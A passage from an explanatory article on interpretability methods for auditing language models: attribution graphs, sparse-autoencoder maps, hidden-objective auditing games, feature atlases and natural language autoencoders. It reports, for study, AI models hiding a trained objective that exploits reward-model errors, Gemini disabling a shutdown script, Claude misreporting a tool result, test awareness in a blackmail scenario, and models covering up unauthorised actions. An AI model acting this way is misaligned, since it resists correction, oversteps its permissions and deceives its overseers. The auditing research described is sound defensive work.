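The transcoder may also produce the right output through different steps than the model uses. With separate transcoders for each layer, a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark produced a chain of features that strengthened one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but if the chain exists in the model, it misrepresents how the model works.

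Researchers answer the objection by intervening in the original model. For 36 + 59, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, Claude answered 98. The approximate size was still right, and the last digit was that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. These results are consistent with two separate paths, but not with the simple account of how Claude gets the last digit.

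Broader tests gave similar results. The estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over later layers, which is a problem for explanations with many steps.

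Some of the agreement is also built into the tests. The researchers usually tried interventions over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. Their method holds activations fixed within the chosen range, so direct effects there must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on changes in Claude's answers, which are not guaranteed to match.

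Interventions provide convincing evidence that the specific steps researchers have tested contribute to an answer. For example, they support the claim that Texas features contributed to "Austin", but they don't show that these features are the whole reason for it. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams could produce alone, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

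### Knowledge graphs of features

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (April 2026) builds a reusable map of one subject, then picks out the part that is active on a given sentence. The researchers used a biology textbook and Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 features each from layers 20 and 21.

They first removed features that had little to do with biology. They compared each feature's activity on the biology textbook with its activity on history and geology textbooks, and shortlisted up to 30,000 features. They then used a language model to check whether each feature's concept was visible in example sentences, belonged to biology, and was more typical of the biology book than of the others.

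The remaining features form two graphs. One links features that are active in the same sentences, using the same measure of joint firing as the cooking and quantities example. The other links features in layer 20 to features in layer 21 through a transcoder. For each unit of the transcoder, the evidence for a link on one token is

evidence = (source active) × (source match) × (unit's strength) × (target match) × (target active)

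Each active term is 1 if its feature is active and 0 if not. The source match is how well the source feature's direction fits what the unit reads, and the target match is how well the unit's output fits what the target feature reads. If the matches are 0.5 and 0.3 and the unit's strength is 4, the evidence is 0.5 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.6 when both features are active and zero otherwise. The researchers add up the evidence over all units and all tokens in the sentence.

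A language model also labels each link, based on sentences where both features are active and sentences where only one is. These link labels can correct a misleading feature label. For example, a feature labelled "yellow" was linked to a feature for national parks, and the sentences where both were active showed that the link was about Yellowstone.

The first graph followed the organisation of the textbook. With links based on sentences, 87% of the total link weight was between features associated with the same chapter. This fell to 81% for paragraphs and 23% for whole chapters. However, when the researchers made the shortlist, they favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book. Two features that are mostly active in different chapters can't often be active in the same sentence, so the selection explains some of the 87%. Repeating the test with features chosen without regard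 to chapters would show how much.

The second graph is closer to an explanation, but its links are weak evidence of cause. A target feature may be active in layer 21 because the residual stream carried it there from layer 20, regardless of what the transcoder unit added. The graph also leaves out the model's output and any competing answer, so it can't show why the model preferred one answer over another. The researchers say that a link is not a literal claim about unique causal structure in the model, and they suggest adding attribution-based links. They hope that such graphs will eventually describe a model's reasoning more faithfully than its written reasoning does, but they don't claim to have shown this.

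### Comparing written reasoning with internal concepts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is easy to read, but it may be a justification that had little influence on the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, from September 2026, tested whether models use the same SAE features with and without a chain of thought. It used four sets of questions on mathematics, logic and science, and five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

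Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The researchers kept only the questions on which both answers agreed, and recorded the active features at the position of the answer. They then removed the features shared by both runs from the direct run and measured

Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

If the model gave its answer a probability of 0.8 and removing the shared features lowered it to 0.2, Δp would be 0.6.

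Removing the shared features had a large effect, nearly as large as removing the same number of the most active features. Removing random features that the two runs did not share had almost no effect, even when it changed the activation by the same amount. The results for individual questions were similar with a larger or sparser SAE (correlations above 0.8).

However, the amount of overlap hardly predicted the effect. Among questions with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A map that shows the same concepts active in both runs is therefore almost no evidence that those concepts produced the answer.

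The result also depends on the layer. Δp was generally highest in the middle-to-late layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. The paper recommends reporting either the highest value or the average over layers. The average is safer for comparing models, because the highest value can come from one unusual layer.

These results show that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the model has written out its reasoning. They are weaker evidence that the written reasoning is faithful. Both runs contain the same question and end in the same answer, so they would share many features even if the reasoning played no part. The researchers checked that the shared features did not merely identify the answer and were not active on every input. Another control would be to give the model a bad argument for the same answer. If the shared features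 and Δp stayed the same, the test would not be measuring the quality of the reasoning.

Some of the influential features did not appear in the written reasoning, so it is an incomplete account of what influenced the answer. In a logic question about Chinese folk art, for example, one shared feature in Gemma 2 9B responded to exam-style text and translations from Chinese. A person explaining the answer would hardly mention that, so such an omission isn't necessarily dishonest.

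### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An explanation of one answer should help a person predict how the model will respond to similar questions. Researchers call this simulatability, and they measure it by comparing how accurately people predict the model's responses with and without the explanation. No published study seems to have measured this for explanations drawn from a concept map.

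The existing user studies test whether people can explore the features. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent 30 minutes with a model that sorts news articles. They looked for features associated with the label "Sports" and features associated with mistakes. In the ConceptViz study, Li and colleagues asked 12 computer science students how well the program helped them understand features and how easy it was to use. People can enjoy a tool and feel that they understand a model without being able to predict what it will do.

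Research on other kinds of explanation suggests that a readable explanation may still do little to help predict a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted another model's answers to altered questions after reading which parts of the original text had influenced that model most. Of these explanations, pointing to the most influential sentence helped most, while rewriting the evidence as fluent prose gave only very small gains.

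Using a language model in place of a person is cheap, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can bypass the explanation and work out the answer itself. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested both people and language models, but with explanations that the models wrote about themselves.

People could bypass a map's explanation in the same way. Someone who has seen the graph for Dallas will correctly predict "Sacramento" for Oakland, but so will anyone who knows the capital of California. A better study would use questions that the model gets wrong. Half of the participants would see the attribution graph for one mistake, and the other half would see only the question and the wrong answer. Both groups would then predict which similar questions the model will get wrong.

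## Using a map to audit a model for safety

Templeton and colleagues searched their dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet for features that could matter for safety and found many, including features for security flaws in code, backdoors, scam emails, flattery, secrecy, power-seeking and biological weapons. Turning up the feature for security flaws made Claude introduce a buffer overflow, a common vulnerability, into code it was completing. Turning up the feature for scam emails made Claude write one, which it normally refused to do.

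These experiments show that the directions can produce harmful behaviour, but not that Claude was inclined towards it. A model has to recognise a scam to refuse to write one, so we would expect both safe and dangerous models to have a feature for scams. Templeton and colleagues therefore warn that a feature for lying doesn't show that the model lies. An auditor who finds a feature with a worrying label still has to establish when the feature is active and what it does.

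### The steps of an audit

An audit that uses a map can follow this order:

1. Name the behaviour in terms of what the model writes or does. "Recommends products nobody asked about" can be counted, but "has bad values" can't.
2. Collect texts in which the model behaves this way and similar texts in which it doesn't, and shortlist the features whose activity differs most between the two sets.
3. Switch the shortlisted features off, or turn them up, on new prompts. Measure the behaviour, and check that unrelated abilities survive.
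4. Try to reach the same finding with a simpler tool, such as reading the outputs, changing the prompt, or training a classifier directly on the activations.
5. State what the map could have missed, given its layer, its training text and the size of its dictionary.

The second step depends on how the auditor ranks the features. Here are some invented averages for a model that slips product recommendations into its answers:

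| Feature | Activity with recommendation | Activity without | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 1.02 |
| Desserts | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Advertising | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Misspelled names | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 20 |

The most active feature is for friendly tone, which has almost nothing to do with the behaviour. Ranking features by ratio puts misspelled names first, although that feature is barely active. Ranking by difference puts advertising first. The difference for desserts may only mean that the first set of texts has more recipes. If so, the auditor should match the two sets more carefully.

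Large dictionaries also produce false positives by chance. If each of 65,536 irrelevant features has a 1% chance of looking different between the two sets, about 655 of them will. The shortlist therefore needs to be checked on texts that weren't used to make it.

This procedure starts from a behaviour the auditor already suspects. If nobody knows what is wrong with a model, the auditor has to use the map to look for possible problems.

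### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, then challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only talk to the model, without access to its activations or training data.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the game, which shows how such a model is made. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a research paper that doesn't exist. The paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes with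 chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Claude to act on 47 of these biases while concealing the reason. To win, an auditor who notices the chocolate must also discover that Claude is exploiting what it has learned about errors in reward models.

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave it to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use an SAE. A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers also ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers found that interpretability tools and data search were key to winning. In one investigation, an agent used the interpretability tools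 to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

The SAE's contribution depended heavily on its training text. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on text that did not include them. The researchers suggest that the first SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. Such a tool would still be useful to a company that can train an SAE on all its own data, but much less useful to an outside auditor who has to use ordinary web text.

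Their own version of the game used a newer model as the auditor and an SAE trained on generic text. The SAE did not reliably improve the agents' success rate under any conditions. It had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The missing feature is consistent with the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, in which concepts that were rare in the text rarely got their own features.

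The game is also an imperfect stand-in for a real audit. Bricken and colleagues developed their agents on the same game they used to test them, which may have inflated the success rates. They note that implanted behaviours may differ from those that arise by accident, and that agents lose track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't.

### A reference atlas for new models

An SAE trained on one model does not show whether a feature is unusual. An auditor who finds a feature for product placement, for example, would want to know whether every model has one. Wu and Che's *Reference Feature Atlases* tries to answer this question by comparing each new model with a panel of models that researchers have already studied.

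The atlas is a crosscoder with 65,536 features, trained on four models at once, with one shared list of feature strengths, z, and a separate decoder for each model. To attach a new model, the auditor runs the same text through the panel and the new model, keeps the atlas fixed, and fits one more decoder:

h_new ≈ D_new·z

The part that this decoder can't predict is the residual:

r = h_new − D_new·z

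The auditor trains a second, smaller SAE on r, the difference between the new model's activation and the atlas's prediction. If the activation is (3, 4) and the atlas predicts (3, 1), the second SAE receives (0, 3) as input. Puri and colleagues' Atlas-Alignment does not include this second SAE.

The strengths in z come entirely from the panel of reference models, so an active atlas feature shows only that those models responded to the text. Wu and Che therefore count a feature as evidence about the new model only if something connects it to that model, such as a long decoder direction there or a change in the model's behaviour when they intervene on the feature.

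One experiment tested whether atlas features work in a model that was not used to build the atlas. It used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. One atlas left out Mistral and the other left out Qwen, and each was tested on the model it left out. Strengthening features associated with refusal raised Mistral's refusals on 100 harmful requests from 28% to 58% and Qwen's from 74% to 98%. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests, though with a sample of that size, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3%.

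This is good evidence that an auditor can reuse at least some features without interpreting them again. It doesn't test the second dictionary, which is supposed to capture what is new.

### Six runs with planted objectives

To test the second dictionary, Wu and Che planted three objectives in Mistral and Qwen: promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory that planets move on epicycles, and encouraging belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They did this by training LoRAs, small sets of additional weights that change a model's behaviour. They fitted the new decoder on neutral text so that it wouldn't learn to predict the planted behaviour. Then they generated answers that showed each objective, along with ordinary answers for comparison, and trained the second SAE on the residuals.

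They ran this with three random seeds on each of the two models. In all six runs, the feature with the largest difference between the two kinds of answer was related to the planted objective. For Lunaria Mousse, the texts that most strongly activated these features included "signature mousse cakes".

On Mistral, they compared the atlas with two other methods, an SAE trained on Mistral alone and a crosscoder trained on Mistral and Llama.

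| Method | Text needed for each new model | Average rank of the best related feature | Median activity ratio, objective to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on Mistral alone | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 |
| Atlas and second SAE | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 | 8.5 |

Neither baseline ranked the objective first, but an auditor who read the top 20 features would probably have found it with any of the three methods. The baselines' leading features also separated the two kinds of answer slightly better than the third method's did. Wu and Che did not retrain the baselines for Qwen.

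The second SAE is trained on far less text than the baselines, but this comparison leaves out the resources needed to build the atlas. Its training text also gives it an advantage unrelated to the atlas. For Lunaria Mousse on Mistral, 59% of its 17,056 training tokens came from answers that showed the planted objective, while the baselines' 400 million tokens must have come almost entirely from other text. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts, without subtracting the atlas's prediction, would show how much of the improvement comes from the atlas.

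The objectives were also not well hidden, because they appeared in the models' answers to every audit prompt, and the auditors already had those prompts. Comparing word counts in the two sets of answers would be enough to find "Lunaria". In the Anthropic game, by contrast, the model was trained to conceal its objective, and the auditors had to work out which questions to ask.

Wu and Che tested causation by combining the directions of the top six features and subtracting the result at every step while the model was writing. The share of answers showing the objective fell from 100% to 58.8% at a strength of 14, 5% at 15 and zero at 16. Ordinary answers still didn't mention the objective, but they hadn't mentioned it before either, so this doesn't show that the intervention was harmless. Wu and Che acknowledge that it can make answers generic. Subtracting a random direction of the same size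 would be a useful comparison, because any large enough disruption to the model will also stop it from recommending mousse.

### What the atlas fails to reconstruct

The atlas reconstructs even the models in its reference panel imperfectly, although Wu and Che describe the residual as what lies outside the panel. The table shows the FVU and the rise in next-token loss (in nats) for the two models that were in one panel and left out of the other.

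| Model | FVU in the panel | FVU left out | Rise in loss in the panel | Rise in loss left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

When Qwen is left out of the panel, 73% of its variance is in the residual, but 53% would be unexplained even if it were included. Much of the residual is therefore the ordinary error of a sparse dictionary. A feature that the second SAE finds in the residual might also exist in Llama or Gemma. Ruling this out would require analysing their residuals in the same way.

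Wu and Che argue that Qwen fits poorly when left out because it differs from the panel, since an atlas that includes Qwen fits the same activations much better. They are partly right, but an atlas that includes Qwen takes Qwen's own activations as input, while one that leaves it out must predict them from four other models. It would therefore lose some accuracy even if Qwen had no unusual concepts. Mistral's fit also gets worse when it is left out. But leaving Qwen out raises the loss almost four times as much as leaving Mistral out, and reduces the typical probability of the correct token by 65%, so Qwen probably does differ more from its panel than Mistral does.

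To find out how it differs, they trained a second SAE on Qwen's residuals from neutral web text and compared 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones. The features that stood out were about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, election irregularities, and arguments that put law and order ahead of individual rights. Mistral's residual also had political features, about denying protest permits and treating surveillance as a defence against terrorism.

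Subtracting a direction built from the Qwen features changed the model's answers. Refusals to discuss politically sensitive topics fell from 100% to 64% on one set of prompts, and the share of answers that emphasised law and order fell from 100% to 42% on another. Performance on 100 prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and weather stayed essentially the same.

Each percentage comes from 1,000 answers to only 20 prompts, chosen so that Qwen always showed the behaviour before the intervention. An automatic rule scored the answers, with no human check. Wu and Che found no political prompts in their set on which Qwen was neutral, so they couldn't test whether the direction affects the slant specifically or political answers in general. They also withheld the prompts, partly to protect collaborators with ties to countries where the topics are sensitive, so the result is hard to check.

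They describe the finding as relative to the panel, whose four models were all trained in the West. If the panel had included other Chinese models, the same features might have become part of the atlas, and Qwen would no longer have stood out. For safety, a flaw shared by the whole panel is more worrying. If every model in the panel flatters its users, flattery becomes part of the atlas and the second dictionary won't flag it.

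### Comparisons with probes, steering and prompting

When the auditor already knows what to look for, simpler tools have usually done at least as well as SAEs. The main alternative for detection is a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, and training sets the direction w and the constant b so that the score is positive for one kind of text, such as harmful requests, and negative for the other. An SAE probe uses the strengths of a few features instead of x.

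*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAE probes largely failed to generalise better than linear probes to new kinds of text, although the team at Google DeepMind had predicted that they would. The argument for SAE probes was that a probe limited to a few features, such as those for weapons and fraud, would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. For example, if all the harmful requests in the data are short, a linear probe may learn to detect short requests and then miss a long harmful one.

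In March 2025, the team published a test on detecting harmful requests. SAE probes did worse than linear probes on types of request not in the training data. Training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap. This may be partly because an SAE probe can't use anything in the SAE's reconstruction error, and because features are often inactive on texts that fit their labels.

SAEs also gave poor results for unlearning, which means removing knowledge of a subject from a model. For changing behaviour, a common alternative is a steering vector made from two sets of prompts:

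v = average activation on prompts with the concept − average activation on prompts without it

Anthropic used such a vector when auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues note that SAEs did not beat this simple method, despite hopes that SAEs would find cleaner directions.

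Sometimes an audit doesn't need activations. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a list of mathematics problems to solve and access to a script that would shut it down. It sometimes disabled the script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to put the problems or the shutdown first. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. Training an SAE on Gemini's activations would have taken far more resources and could hardly have given a clearer answer.

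These comparisons are a strong argument against using an SAE as the default tool for detection or steering. They are less relevant to auditing for unknown problems, because a probe needs labelled examples and a steering vector needs two sets of prompts, and an auditor can't supply either for a behaviour they haven't thought of.

### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

Nanda and colleagues accept this reply. They call SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but think a researcher with a clear question is better off building a dataset to study it. Their examples of discoveries include features for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, signs that a model was planning ahead, and the hidden objective in Anthropic's game.

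An auditor could use a map to find a suspicious concept and then train a probe to detect it. The probe would take less compute to run, and its errors would be easier to measure on new examples.

But a list of successful discoveries doesn't show how often a map leads an auditor to the right problem, because it leaves out the false leads and the problems the map missed. The Anthropic game is the closest thing to a test of this, and in it an SAE trained on generic text revealed the symptoms but not their cause. Maps seem more promising for finding common concepts in unexpected places, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, than for finding rare concepts, which may have no feature.

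### Descriptions in place of features

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take a different approach to discovery. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with sentences. The model that describes an activation h is called the verbalizer, and the one that rebuilds h from the description is the reconstructor. Training reduces

loss = ‖h − reconstruction(description)‖²

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer would produce nonsense without initial training, because it has never seen an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text before each activation. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries, and the reconstructor learns to read them. This gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises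 it to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

A verbalizer trained this way could develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

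They could also change behaviour by editing a description. For the rabbit couplet from the attribution-graph experiments, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and made similar changes to related words. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two activations. The rhyme changed about half the time, though some new lines were odd.

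### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and Claude replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. Claude also still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. This pointed to a problem with the training data, and the researchers later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

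This is a convincing example of discovery because the descriptions led to a specific prediction that the training data could have disproved.

In another case, the researchers gave Claude an arithmetic problem and a rigged tool to solve it with. The right answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before Claude used the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

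Researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognised a test without saying so. In one test, Claude is going to be replaced and could try to prevent this by blackmailing an engineer who is having an affair. Claude declined, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

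Nobody can check such a description against what Claude believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead varied how recognisable the tests were and looked at whether the descriptions changed. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts counted as aware fell when the researchers subtracted a steering vector for being tested, and tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic.

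The pattern is good evidence that the descriptions respond to something related to recognising a test. The percentages are much less informative, because false positives accumulate. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned an evaluation, and errors were independent, errors alone would make about 5% of transcripts count as aware after 50 descriptions, and about 10% after 100. The method can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than Claude expressed it in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell on the relevant passage.

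### Inventions and costs

The false statements in the descriptions were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and testing any important hypothesis with another method.

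These rules come from claims that people can check against the text. It is unclear whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which matter more to an auditor. A verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible from an activation and describe it as though the activation contained it. An SAE feature may have a wrong label, but its strength is at least a simple calculation from the activation.

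NLAs did better than SAEs in the version of the auditing game described above. Agents with an NLA identified the hidden objective without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the invented Oxford study.

However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the study. It might have mentioned reward-model bias because of information in its own weights rather than in the activation. The researchers see the NLA as drawing out the model's hidden knowledge, which may be enough for an auditor. They could repeat the test with a verbalizer copied from the original Claude 3.5 Haiku to establish what the activation itself contains. The result also depended on the layer, as an NLA trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model described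 individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

NLAs require a lot of compute, which limits how they can be used. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and suggest that SAEs or linear probes might need little enough compute to run on every token of a large training run. An auditor could use these to find suspicious passages, then use an NLA to describe the tokens in them.

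### Changes of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda and colleagues call the new approach pragmatic interpretability. They say a project should start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on a related task that can be tested now, such as finding a hidden objective. They also recommend trying prompting, probes and steering before more complicated methods.

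One reason was disappointment with the earlier work. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress mainly by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In hindsight, the team didn't know what a lower but still substantial error meant for any practical use, and they learned far more from tests such as detecting harmful requests. They gave SAE research a lower priority because it did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. They were still interested in SAE research aimed at problems like the auditing game, and released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month.

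The other reason was that AI models had become more capable. Researchers could now study behaviour that had previously been hypothetical, including resistance to shutdown, but most existing methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments.

A reader commenting on the announcement objected that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody can say in advance how they will be useful. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expect too many to do so because researchers find it more enjoyable. They recommend setting a time limit for open-ended exploration and then testing whether the results help with a real task.

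Anthropic, which built the Claude maps, described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

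Lindsey's reasons concern the need for interpretability more than the failings of earlier methods. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems, because newer models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simple approach that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown may therefore not work for much longer.

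AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigating such incidents often requires knowing what influenced the model when it acted. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

Neither team argues that a full decomposition is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say more ambitious methods might still succeed with enough time and investment. They also say they would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked on an important task.
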